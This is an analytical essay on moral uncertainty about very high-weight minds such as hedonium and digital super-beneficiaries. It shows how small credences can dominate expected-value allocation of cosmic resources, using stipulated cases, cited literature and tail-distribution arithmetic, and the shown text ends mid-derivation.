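# How Small Credences in Very High-Weight Minds Affect the Allocation of Cosmic Resources

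## The question and three cases to test answers on

A civilization that spreads from Earth into space will have to decide which kinds of minds to support with its resources. It could support people who live much as the best-off humans live now, or minds unlike any that exist, designed to have the best experiences that physics allows. Philosophers disagree about how much such minds would matter, and the civilization may have to choose before anyone settles the disagreement. This is a problem of moral uncertainty, in which the decision-maker is unsure what is valuable as well as what will happen. The problem becomes acute when someone gives a small probability to one kind of mind mattering enormously more than the rest. The usual theory of rational choice may then require them to give that kind of mind everything, even though they believe the result will very probably be almost worthless.

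William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a concrete version of the choice in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025). In one future, space is full of "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. In the other, people live lives of achievement, understanding and friendship. If well-being consists only of good conscious experience, the second future wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss, but if well-being also requires goods such as knowledge and friendship, the first future loses almost everything of value. Present-day decisions seldom expose this conflict, since money, health and education improve a life on either theory, but a civilization that can design its minds from scratch would face it.

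In *Will Welfareans Get to Experience the Future?*, Dickens (2025) assumes that value grows roughly in proportion to the amount of welfare and that nothing about the human species is morally special. These premises probably imply that the best possible universe is full of beings much better off than humans, whom Dickens calls Welfareans. Dickens concedes that this conception of Welfareans may be mistaken and that someone else may end up making the real ones. A civilization could therefore accept both premises and still fill a galaxy with the wrong beings.

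The decision may also be hard to reverse. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, gives reasons to think that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous and the defender could raise clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, the first division of space among groups could last indefinitely, along with each group's values.

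### How much there is to allocate

The same paper estimates that about 10²² star systems are accessible. The expansion of space sets this limit. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that distant galaxies recede from Earth at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent today will never reach most of them. The farthest distance it can reach is the integral of c/a(t) from now to the infinite future, where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the factor by which space has stretched since today. Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, this distance is finite. Ord's figure is 16.5 billion light years, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion.

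Ord calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those astronomers can now observe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The reachable universe, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could get to, is smaller if ships travel slower than light. The volume they can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed, so ships at a tenth of the speed of light could get to only a thousandth of the matter. About 98% of matter is either dark matter or thin plasma between the galaxies, and nobody knows whether a civilization could use it. The calculation also assumes that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

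These uncertainties affect how much is at stake more than which use of resources is better. If ships are slow, the happiness machines and the human-like societies would both have a thousandth as much to draw on, and whichever was the better use of a galaxy would still be better. This holds only if value is proportional to resources. For someone who thinks value has a ceiling, the comparison also depends on the total amount of resources available.

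Ord calculates that each year of delay shrinks the affectable universe by about one part in 5 billion, so losing 1% would take about 50 million years. Physical limits therefore leave plenty of time to think, but a race between rival groups to claim star systems would impose a much earlier deadline.

### Moral weight and the optimized substrate

Comparing uses of a galaxy requires a measure of what each use yields. Moral weight here means how much a mind's welfare counts per unit of resources it uses, with a flourishing human-like society set at 1. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives an example in which the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy could therefore support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. If each digital mind is as well off as the human, and its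 welfare counts equally, digital minds have a moral weight of 120.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They offer it as a politer name for philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from others' sacrifices that utilitarians seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to it. A digital mind might become a super-beneficiary because it takes few resources to copy, thinks fast or feels intense pleasure, among other reasons.

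Researchers on animal welfare use "moral weight" in a related but different sense. Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, describes it very roughly as the adjustment that makes the estimated impact of helping animals comparable with that of helping humans. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* equates an animal's moral weight, under some stated assumptions, with its capacity for welfare, which is the range between its best and worst states at a time, multiplied by its lifespan. This measures weight per individual, but for a civilization dividing up galaxies, the resources each individual requires also matter. Minds with very little capacity for welfare could have a high weight if creating them and filling that capacity took almost no resources.

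Moral status is a separate concept, which *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, also from Rethink Priorities, defines as the degree to which a being's welfare matters morally. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that equal pains count equally whoever feels them, and that a mouse generally has less at stake than a human only because it can suffer and enjoy less. Shelly Kagan holds that status comes in degrees, so the same amount of welfare can count for more in a being with more developed capacities. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman status a super-patient, to distinguish it from a super-beneficiary. Status is one factor in moral weight as defined above. If Kagan is right, a mind with twice the status of another has twice the weight, provided it uses the same amount of resources and fares equally well.

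The probability that a mind is conscious has to stay separate from its weight. Suppose one mind certainly has a weight of 10, while another has a one in ten chance of being conscious, with a weight of 100 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Both average 10, but a cautious person may well prefer the first, and couldn't express that preference if the probability were merged into the weight. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* makes a similar separation for animals. It describes a distinct procedure for the probability of sentience, which simulates the relevant traits an animal might have and feeds them into models.

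The most extreme candidate for a high weight is an optimized substrate, meaning matter arranged to produce as much valuable experience per unit of resources as possible. If pleasure is what makes experience valuable, an example would be computer hardware that runs only a mind's pleasure circuits. This version is usually called hedonium, a word that the EA Forum's *Hedonium* page traces to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the broader term "valorium" for whatever yields the most moral value per unit of resources under a given theory of value.

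Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, illustrated how strange hedonium might be by listing ways an AI whose only goal is pleasure could save resources. It could leave out memory, perception, language and executive function. It could simulate minds coarsely, ignoring what happens below the level of whole circuits, or look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them. It could also have many minds share most of their machinery. Each step makes the resources go further but gives sceptics another reason to doubt that anything of value remains. Some of the features that could give hedonium enormous weight therefore also keep many people's confidence in it low.

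### The model and the cases

A very simple model is enough to compare the possible answers. Total resources are 1. The civilization gives a share x to the optimized substrate and the remaining 1 − x to flourishing societies. If the substrate has moral weight w, the universe is worth

V = (1 − x) + wx.

A universe made up entirely of flourishing societies is worth 1, and one made up entirely of substrate is worth w. The civilization controls x. It does not know w, but it has a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) in each possible value. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives.

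In the remote case, the civilization has a credence of one in a million that the optimized substrate has a weight of one billion. Otherwise the weight is 0.001, which represents views on which the substrate is almost worthless, perhaps because it is barely conscious or because bliss without a life around it counts for little. The civilization is therefore almost certain that filling the universe with substrate would lose 99.9% of the value that flourishing societies would have produced.

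The moderate case has the same form but less extreme numbers, with a 5% credence that the weight is 10,000 and a 95% credence that it is 0.001. People insure their houses against risks much smaller than 5%, so anyone who is still unwilling to give the substrate everything in this case must have some objection besides the small probability.

In the suffering case, the options are to settle a share y of the universe with flourishing societies and to leave the rest empty, at value 0. These societies depend on machinery, such as computers and background programs. The civilization has a credence of one in a million that this machinery's suffering is one billion times as bad as the societies are good. If it is, the universe is worth y − 1,000,000,000y, and if not, the universe is worth y. Rethink Priorities considers a similar possibility in research on animals, that subsystems within a brain are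 conscious in addition to the whole. Some people would favour an empty cosmos for other reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives from which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the cosmos as a nature preserve.

The table gives the value of the universe for three choices of the share, which is x in the remote and moderate cases and y in the suffering case.

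| Case | Possibility | Credence | Share 0 | Share 1% | Share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Substrate has weight one billion | 0.0001% | 1 | about 10 million | 1 billion |
| Remote | Substrate has weight 0.001 | 99.9999% | 1 | 0.99001 | 0.001 |
| Moderate | Substrate has weight 10,000 | 5% | 1 | 100.99 | 10,000 |
| Moderate | Substrate has weight 0.001 | 95% | 1 | 0.99001 | 0.001 |
| Suffering | Machinery suffers | 0.0001% | 0 | about −10 million | about −1 billion |
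| Suffering | Machinery does not suffer | 99.9999% | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

All of these numbers are stipulated to show the structure of the problem. They are not estimates of how much hedonium matters or how likely computers are to suffer.

The model makes two assumptions that some of the answers reject. One is that value is proportional to resources, so that a second galaxy of substrate adds as much value as the first. In a comment on Dickens's post, David Manheim objected that simulating the same wonderful experience a billion times is certainly not a billion times better than simulating it once. Dickens disagreed, and added that the point matters little because the beings could all have different experiences. That reply addresses repetition but not the view that even varied goods add less and less value as they accumulate.

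The other assumption is that "a billion times" refers to an amount of welfare, adjusted for status where status varies. This leaves open how amounts and probabilities should combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead define quantities of value through gambles, which would settle that question, the hardest one, without argument. On their definition, one future is more than twice as good as another if an even chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than the second for certain. If the remote case used this definition, a weight of one billion would mean that any chance above one in a billion of a universe of substrate, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed universe of flourishing societies. A person who refused that gamble would only be denying that the weight was so high.

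This assumes that amounts of welfare make sense without reference to gambles. That is easier to accept for pleasure than for preference satisfaction because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the standard construction of utility defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences.

Philosophers have proposed several rules for turning such numbers into an allocation. A civilization can maximize expected value, even if nearly all of that value comes from one improbable outcome. If it accepts bounded value, it also maximizes expected value, but on a scale that can approach a fixed limit and never exceed it. Under tail discounting, it ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to a fixed total probability, and decides based on the rest. If it is averse to risk, it gives bad outcomes more influence than their probabilities alone would. If its preferences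 are incomplete, it may find that two allocations are not equally good but that neither is better, and may then choose either. Or it can divide the resources by credence, so that if it has 5% credence in a moral view, it uses 5% of the universe's resources according to that view.

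## Reasons to think some minds could matter vastly more

Someone could give no credence to weights of 10,000 or one billion on the grounds that nobody can picture a life so much better than a human one. Nozick's utility monster raises this difficulty, because the monster has to gain more from each resource than everyone else together loses by giving it up.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered how good the life of Nozick's utility monster would have to be to justify giving it almost everything. Billions of people would live on starvation rations, and a small fraction of the monster's wealth would relieve a great deal of their misery. For the monster's gain to outweigh that misery, its life would have to be millions of times as good as that of anyone we know. Parfit compared the gap to the one between the best human lives and the life of an oyster, if oysters are conscious at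 all. He wrote that we cannot imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way" and called the monster a deep impossibility, meaning that it would require a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature.

Parfit still allowed that a deeply impossible case could partly test a moral principle. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) took the stricter view that we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot imagine. Either way, his point limits how much the utility monster can prove against utilitarianism, but it is much weaker as evidence that a life like the monster's could not exist. An oyster could not imagine a human life either, and the laws of human nature do not constrain someone designing a different kind of mind.

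Parfit also described an easily imagined utility monster, an enormous population whose lives contain only "muzak and potatoes" and are barely worth living, but whose total happiness exceeds that of any smaller, happier population. He thought nobody could produce the greatest total happiness this way in practice, because each person uses many resources just to reach a life worth living. A civilization that designed its own minds might cut the resources needed for this to almost nothing. It could then get an extreme amount of welfare from a galaxy even if no life there was extraordinary.

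### Nine paths to a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might turn resources into well-being more efficiently than humans do. They argue that with so many ways, at least one is likely to work. But some of them matter much less than others for allocating a galaxy.

One reason is reproductive capacity. People can copy software as fast as they can build hardware to run it, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that a larger population produces more total welfare but not more per unit of resources. The objection is sound, and something similar applies to subjective speed. Digital minds might think thousands or even millions of times faster than humans, but over a wide range of speeds, doubling the speed requires nearly twice as much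 hardware. A mind that lives a thousand years in one calendar year therefore uses almost a thousand times the hardware, and its moral weight per unit of hardware hardly changes.

Digital minds need no food, housing or medicine, and virtual goods take few resources to produce, which raises welfare per unit of resources. But a flourishing human-like society could also run on computers and would then have most of the same savings. An optimized substrate can therefore have a weight far above 1 only if it has some advantage that human-like minds cannot share.

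Several of the other paths might also lead to minds that matter vastly more. Human pleasures fade through boredom and tolerance, and designers could remove these limits so that a mind spent far more of its time in good states, which Shulman and Bostrom call hedonic skew. If well-being consists of satisfied preferences, designers could create minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Many philosophers would not count such a trivial wish, but a digital mind could instead have ordinary desires for love and knowledge and satisfy them in virtual reality. If well-being includes objective goods such as achievement and friendship, digital minds might pursue ever more elaborate projects without tiring, or sustain more and deeper friendships. The forum post points out that a good life may need a balance of such goods. A mind that never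 tired of one pleasure might never move on to anything else.

**Hedonic range.** Designers might also create pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary argument for this. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, but no meal or sexual encounter can gain it as much in so short a time. We should therefore expect natural selection to have made the worst pains more intense, second for second, than the best pleasures. An engineered mind would not inherit this asymmetry, so its pleasures might be as intense as the worst human pains.

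This is a good reason to think that human pleasure falls short of what is possible, but it only supports the possibility of pleasures as strong as existing pains. Shulman and Bostrom say only that bliss further outside human experience "might also be possible". They consider the suggestion that intensity reaches a maximum once a feeling takes up all of a mind's attention, and reply that a larger mind could contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience. A larger mind also uses more resources, so this reply supports a high moral weight only if the amount of experience grows faster than the resources used.

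**Preference strength.** On theories that identify well-being with satisfied preferences, a mind might matter more because its preferences are stronger. But the standard construction of utility gives no common scale for different minds, because if a function u represents an agent's choices, then so does au + b, for any positive number a and any number b. A programmer could multiply all of a mind's utilities by a billion without changing any of its decisions, and it would be odd if this made the mind a billion times more important.

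Some philosophers scale every agent's utilities so that each agent counts equally. That mostly rules out super-beneficiaries of this kind, but Shulman and Bostrom object that it could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Equal scaling also ignores the emotional force that people use to judge how much they and others want something. These objections cast doubt on equal scaling but do not show that superhumanly strong preferences are possible, and the forum post's criticism that the paper offers little argument for that possibility is fair.

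**Mind scale.** The argument from size assumes less about what well-being is. Designers could build minds of any size, from insect-like minds to ones that use more computation than all of humanity. Larger minds use more resources and presumably have more welfare, so the best size depends on which grows faster. Suppose a mind uses s units of resources, where a human-like mind uses 1, and has welfare sᵏ. Its welfare per unit of resources is then sᵏ⁻¹. The smallest minds are the most efficient if k is below 1, the largest are if k is above 1, and size makes no difference if k is exactly 1.

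If k is one half, for example, a mind that uses a millionth of the resources of a human-like mind has a thousandth of its welfare. A million of these small minds would use the same resources as one human-like mind and have a thousand times as much welfare in total. If k is one and a half, a single mind that uses a million times the resources of a human-like mind has a thousand times as much welfare per unit of resources.

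Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if the relationship between size and efficiency changed direction at about our size, or if some important threshold lay there. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a suspicious coincidence, though less so on theories that define well-being by reference to human nature. Even if human size were ideal, the human brain's structure probably would not be. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people appear just as aware as anyone else, and their moral status is no lower.

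This argument makes it likely that some other design is more efficient than ours, but it does not show by how much. If k is 0.99, minds a millionth of our size are only about 15% more efficient. Very small minds may also not be conscious, although Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness, when specified in enough detail to apply to computers, seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. The same arithmetic applies to suffering, so if small minds produce feeling efficiently, a society's background programs might contain far more suffering than its citizens' lives contain good, as in the suffering case.

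All nine paths concern how much a mind benefits, whereas a super-patient would have stronger claims because of its moral status. Some philosophers deny that super-patients are possible because they think humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. Kagan and others think a mind with greater psychological capacities could have a higher status. If status multiplies the importance of welfare, a mind that is 100 times as efficient as a human and has 10 times the status has a weight of 1,000. But on some views, high status creates separate duties, such as a duty not to sacrifice the being, and a single number cannot represent these duties.

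Multiplying several gains in efficiency can also produce very large estimates. Designers might improve how much of the time minds feel good, how intense the feeling is and how little machinery each mind needs. If these improvements are independent, a factor of about 22 in each gives the moderate case's weight of 10,000. The remote case would need a factor of 1,000 in each, which is harder to defend. If people in a flourishing society already spend a tenth of their time in their best states, the first improvement cannot exceed a factor of ten, and the other two would have to average at least 10,000 each.

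### How far the best uses exceed the rest

*Beyond Existential Risk* examines a more general claim, which it calls Extremity of the Best. According to this claim, the best use of resources gets far more value out of each unit than nearly any other use that is likely to occur. The paper then makes the claim exact. Let D be the probability distribution over how efficiently the future will use resources that our evidence best supports, assuming no extinction in the near term. The paper derives two further distributions from it:

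- D* keeps only the uses of resources with positive value, and leaves out any that are at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of D.
- D° keeps only the uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in D.

Extremity of the Best is true if D° has an expected value more than 1,000 times that of D*. For instance, if ordinary worthwhile uses averaged 1, the claim would be true if the best use yielded 10,000 and false if it yielded 500.

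Almost every way of arranging matter is worthless, but this does not mean that almost everything a future civilization would choose to make is worthless. The paper gives the example of cars, which General Motors makes reliably even though almost no arrangement of matter is a working car. Physics also limits how much computation a given amount of resources can support, so efficiency presumably has a maximum.

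Even if the claim is true, the weight of an optimized substrate could be fairly modest. The claim compares the best use with an average of other likely uses, many of which could be much worse than a flourishing society. If the best use is 1,000 times as good as that average, and a flourishing society is 100 times as good as the average, the substrate's weight is only 10.

Some of the evidence that some minds could matter vastly more than others comes from people who have had extraordinary experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky wrote that a person might trade ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness that came with his epilepsy. Ten years is about 300 million seconds, so taken literally, this makes a second of that happiness tens of millions of times as valuable as a second of ordinary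 life. But a novelist's praise of ecstasy is not a reliable measure of its value, and neither man had to make the trade.

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) tried to measure such differences more systematically. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, and a distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. The rival view is that the ratio is at most 10, or that experiences beyond that range are too rare to matter.

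In 2019 the researchers ran a pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They received 110 responses and discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots or people who were not trying. The remaining 97 people described their most intense pleasures and pains, scored them from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the top experience was than the second most intense. After removing ambiguous and inconsistent answers, the researchers had 77 estimates each for pain and pleasure. The median was 2 for both. The means were 5.6 for pain and 6.0 for pleasure, because a few people gave ratios as high as 50 or 99. The researchers also excluded six answers of 100 or more, although these would have supported their hypothesis.

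If the range of intensity were narrow, a person's two most intense experiences would usually be close in intensity. A twofold gap between them is therefore some evidence of a wide range, since about seven doublings span a factor of 100. But the survey measured only one of those doublings, and the rest are extrapolated. In simulations, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also found that the answers fitted a heavy-tailed distribution better than a bell curve. Because they rescaled the real and simulated answers to run from 0 to 1, this result is about the distribution's shape, not the size of the ratios.

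People also found the task hard, and more than a tenth of the 97 gave their second most intense experience a higher score than their most intense one. Others may have exaggerated or misremembered. Even a factor of 100 between the mildest and the most intense human feelings falls far short of a factor of 10,000 between a flourishing society and something better. The survey is modest evidence that intensity can vary more than a scale from 0 to 10 suggests, but we cannot use it to find the limit for non-human minds.

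Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, provides evidence against the idea that some minds could matter vastly more. Under a Weber-Fechner law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each tenfold increase in the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. Our perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows this pattern, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. If so, even a much larger input would make an experience only slightly better.

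*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that the law could hold within each kind of experience while the kinds differ enormously from one another. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, yet holding one may be vastly better than eating ice cream. More basically, these laws are limited evidence about optimized minds because they relate a feeling to a stimulus outside the body, whereas a designer would need to know how much computation it takes to produce the feeling directly.

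People's attitudes to gambles also count against extreme values. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports informal polls in which people generally refused to risk a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They may have refused because they didn't want to die, so the paper offers a comparison without that risk. The choice is between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten years of neutral experience. If the best possible experience were more than 1,000 times as good as your own best, the gamble would have the higher expected value, but most people would probably take the guarantee.

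A dislike of risk could explain that choice, but the paper has a version without risk. Instead of the gamble, you get three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. This is better in total if the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as your best so far. The guarantee still seems at least as attractive. But people who choose it have never had the experience they are turning down, so Parfit's point about imagination applies to them too. Evolution also didn't shape human brains to feel as much well-being as possible, so people's preferences may reveal little about the best that other minds could feel.

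The paper concludes that we should be agnostic about Extremity of the Best, and that other theories of value make the question harder still. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, for example, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. Someone who is agnostic about a factor of 1,000 cannot dismiss high weights, but that agnosticism doesn't directly support a factor of one billion.

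### What experts expected in 2025

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about minds of this kind in February and March 2025. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people working on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who said they had no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds plausible or important.

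The participants estimated how much of all digital welfare would come from minds that each had more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but the mean was 23.1% because a minority gave much higher figures.

These figures cover only the first ten years after the first digital mind is created, so they are not probabilities that such minds are possible at all. Participants also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. The question did not cover the far future, when a civilization might be dividing up galaxies. Many sceptics thought that ten years was too short for the necessary breakthroughs, or that companies would have little commercial reason to build such minds. Neither obstacle would stop a technologically mature civilization that wanted to create as much welfare as possible.

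The questionnaire, which Caviola and Saad (2025) published as *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*, limits the result in other ways. Its instructions excluded any digital mind with much less welfare capacity than a typical human, and therefore an optimized substrate made of countless tiny minds. It also encouraged participants to answer for the middle of their range of plausible outcomes, so someone with a 5% credence in enormously important minds could follow the instructions and answer 0%.

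Participants who gave more weight to super-beneficiaries argued that digital welfare has no clear upper limit, and that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. Some thought that utilitarians might create such minds deliberately. Others expected these minds to supply either almost none of the total welfare or almost all of it.

### Diminishing returns and meaningless comparisons

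One objection from the survey's sceptics that would still apply in the far future is that welfare may grow more slowly than computing power. Extra processing might let a mind behave in more sophisticated ways, or tell similar feelings apart, without making it much happier. This is a strong objection to a single giant mind having a thousand times a human's welfare. But a civilization that found this to be true could build many small minds instead, which, by the arithmetic of mind scale, would produce more welfare per unit of computing power than human-sized ones. Diminishing returns within each mind therefore change what the best substrate would look like more than they reduce its weight. The weight would stay low only if returns also diminished across separate minds, or if small minds had no welfare at all.

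A deeper objection is that "a thousand times a human's welfare" may not mean anything. People can compare their own pleasures, at least roughly, but nobody can feel another mind's pleasure and compare it with their own. *Questions about and Objections* suggests that the best solution to this problem probably makes every conscious mind's greatest possible pleasure equally intense, in which case no mind could feel more intense pleasure than a human can.

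That view would not necessarily lower the weight of an optimized substrate, because it rules out one way to reach extreme weights but makes another much easier. If the peak pleasure of a tiny mind is as intense as a human's, and equally intense pleasures count equally, then a tiny mind that uses a millionth of the resources could have a weight of around a million.

A commenter on the post suggested a way to compare minds without assuming that their peaks are equal. Two identical brains in the same state presumably feel the same. We could imagine changing one of them in small steps, for example by making some of the neurons that cause pain less sensitive, and ask at each step whether its experience had become more or less intense. This might show which of two minds feels more, but the commenter doubted that it would always show how much more, particularly if some changes increased the intensity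 and others reduced it. The method would also be of little use for minds that produce feelings in completely different ways from ours.

Fischer and Sebo (2024), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, are somewhat more hopeful, arguing that comparing the welfare of humans and AI systems will be difficult but may be tractable. If they are wrong, and there is no fact about how an optimized substrate compares with a human-like society, then the substrate's weight, in the sense the cases require, would be undefined rather than zero. Someone who is 90% confident that the comparison is meaningless still has to decide how to act on the 10% chance that it is meaningful.

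## How a small credence comes to decide the whole allocation

For a civilization that maximizes expected value, a chance far below 10% can settle the whole allocation. In the model, a universe with a share x of optimized substrate is worth (1 − x) + wx, which equals 1 + x(w − 1). If E[w] is the substrate's expected weight, the expected value is

E[V] = 1 + x(E[w] − 1).

This is a straight line in x. If E[w] is above 1, every extra galaxy of substrate adds the same positive amount, so the best share is 100%. If E[w] is below 1, every extra galaxy subtracts the same amount, so the best share is 0. If E[w] is exactly 1, all shares are equally good.

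In the remote case, the one-in-a-million credence contributes 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 to the expected weight, and the remaining credence contributes about 0.001. The substrate gets everything, although the resulting universe is almost certainly worth 0.001. In the moderate case, the 5% credence contributes 500. The substrate again gets everything, with a 95% chance that the universe is worth 0.001. In the suffering case, settling a share y has an expected value of y − 1,000y = −999y, so the best share is 0 and the civilization leaves the universe empty, although settling it would almost certainly have been good.

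Each of these decisions would stay the same even if the credence were much lower. In the remote case, the credence in the substrate's enormous weight could fall from one in a million to about one in a billion, and the substrate would still get everything. In the moderate case, the credence could fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

The same reasoning applies when several kinds of substrate compete. If one has an expected weight of 1,000 and another 990, the first gets all the resources. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if value is linear in resources, each parcel contributes separately to the total. Some arrangement of matter must then yield the most value per unit, and the best future repeats it as many times as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet with a long history, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.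 Variety has no value of its own in such a future, except within the repeated unit.

Very small credences can also offset one another. Suppose the civilization in the remote case thinks the substrate might suffer instead, with a weight of minus one billion. If its credence in this is also one in a million, the two possibilities cancel, the expected weight falls to about 0.001, and flourishing societies get all the resources. If its credence in the suffering is 0.99 in a million, the expected weight is about 10, and the substrate gets them all. The whole allocation therefore depends on a 1% difference in credence, and nobody can judge such unlikely possibilities that precisely.

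### Why a large universe does not average out the risk

Insurers can accept many separate risks because gains on some policies offset losses on others. A civilization with billions of galaxies could spread its risk in the same way if the chance of a high weight were independent in each galaxy. With 20 billion galaxies and a one-in-a-million chance in each of a weight of one billion, about 20,000 would have that weight. The average weight would almost certainly be within a few per cent of 1,000, and filling the universe with substrate would carry little risk.

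But the galaxies are not independent gambles. The civilization is unsure whether a certain kind of matter is conscious, how intense its experiences are and whether bliss alone is worth much, and the answers are the same in every galaxy. If the matter is nearly worthless in one galaxy, it is nearly worthless in all 20 billion. Adding galaxies raises the stakes but leaves the chance of success at one in a million. The expected value per galaxy is 1,000 whether or not the gambles are independent, so a maximizer of expected value treats the two cases alike. Someone who accepts expected value only because it works out well over many independent gambles does not have that reason to accept it here.

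A civilization could reduce this risk by investigating before it acts. If it could learn the true weight, it would choose substrate when the weight was one billion and flourishing societies otherwise. In the remote case, this would raise the expected value only from about 1,000 to about 1,001. The civilization should therefore give up at most 0.1% of its resources for the answer, even though the answer would almost certainly save it from a universe worth 0.001. In the moderate case, the limit is about 0.2%. Each year of delay loses only about one part in 5 billion of the civilization's resources, so even a 0.1% loss would allow about 5 million years of research. But if rivals were claiming star systems in the meantime, a maximizer would soon stop investigating and start building.

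### How the tail supplies the expected value

The remote and moderate cases allow only two possible weights, but a real civilization would probably spread its credence over many. A natural choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the weight follows a bell curve. This distribution arises when a quantity is the product of many independent factors. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of personal wealth, and a substrate's weight could likewise be the product of several separate efficiency gains.

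Suppose the median weight is 1 and the standard deviation is a factor of 100. The civilization then thinks the substrate is equally likely to be better or worse than a flourishing society, and has about 68% credence that the weight is between 0.01 and 100. Four independent factors, each with a standard deviation of a factor of 10, would together produce this much uncertainty. A lognormal distribution with median 1 has a mean of exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the weight. Here σ is ln 100, or about 4.6, so the expected weight is about 40,000.

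The 1% of the credence on the highest weights supplies about 99% of the expected weight, a pattern called tail dominance. The true weight has only about a 1% chance of exceeding its expected value. Half of the expected weight comes from possibilities above 1.6 billion, to which the civilization gives a total credence of about two in a million. Ordinary-looking uncertainty can therefore produce a credence much like the one in the remote case, without anyone singling out a weight of one billion.

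The expected weight also depends heavily on the spread:

| Standard deviation | Median weight | Expected weight | Part supplied by the top 1% of credence | Chance that the true weight exceeds the expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 1 | about 14 | 49% | 12% |
| Factor of 100 | 1 | about 40,000 | 99% | 1% |
| Factor of 1,000 | 1 | about 23 billion | over 99.99% | 0.03% |

Three people could agree on the most reasonable single guess for the weight and still differ by a factor of more than a billion in the expected weight, only because they disagreed about how uncertain to be. Greater uncertainty therefore strengthens the extreme conclusion, and lowering the median weight does little to weaken it. For example, with a standard deviation of a factor of 100, the substrate would get everything unless the median weight were below about 1/40,000.

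MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if you doubt the distribution is so wide, being uncertain whether the tail is fat gives your overall distribution a fat tail. For example, if you have 90% credence in the narrowest distribution in the table and 10% in the widest, your expected weight is about 2.3 billion, and nearly all of it comes from the widest distribution. The mathematics is correct, but the size of the effect depends on how wide a distribution you take seriously. Replacing the widest distribution with the middle one would lower the expected weight to about 4,000.

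A lognormal also gives no credence to zero or negative weights. Leaving out zero, which would be the right weight if the substrate were not conscious, matters little, since 90% credence in zero would only divide the expected weight by ten. Leaving out negative weights matters more, because an equally heavy negative tail could cancel the positive one. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that resources can produce suffering, so ordinary lognormal and Pareto distributions cannot fully describe how efficiently the future might use them.

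### The assumed maximum

In a Pareto distribution, extreme values are more common still. With a minimum weight of 1 and an exponent of 0.5, the credence that the weight exceeds t is 1/√t, so exceeding 10,000 has a chance of 1% and exceeding one trillion has a chance of one in a million. Without a maximum, the expected weight is infinite. Suppose instead that the weight cannot exceed some cap C. The density is then proportional to t^(−1.5) between 1 and C, and the expected weight is

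∫₁^C t^(−0.5) dt ÷ ∫₁^C t^(−1.5) dt = 2(√C − 1) ÷ 2(1 − 1/√C) = √C.

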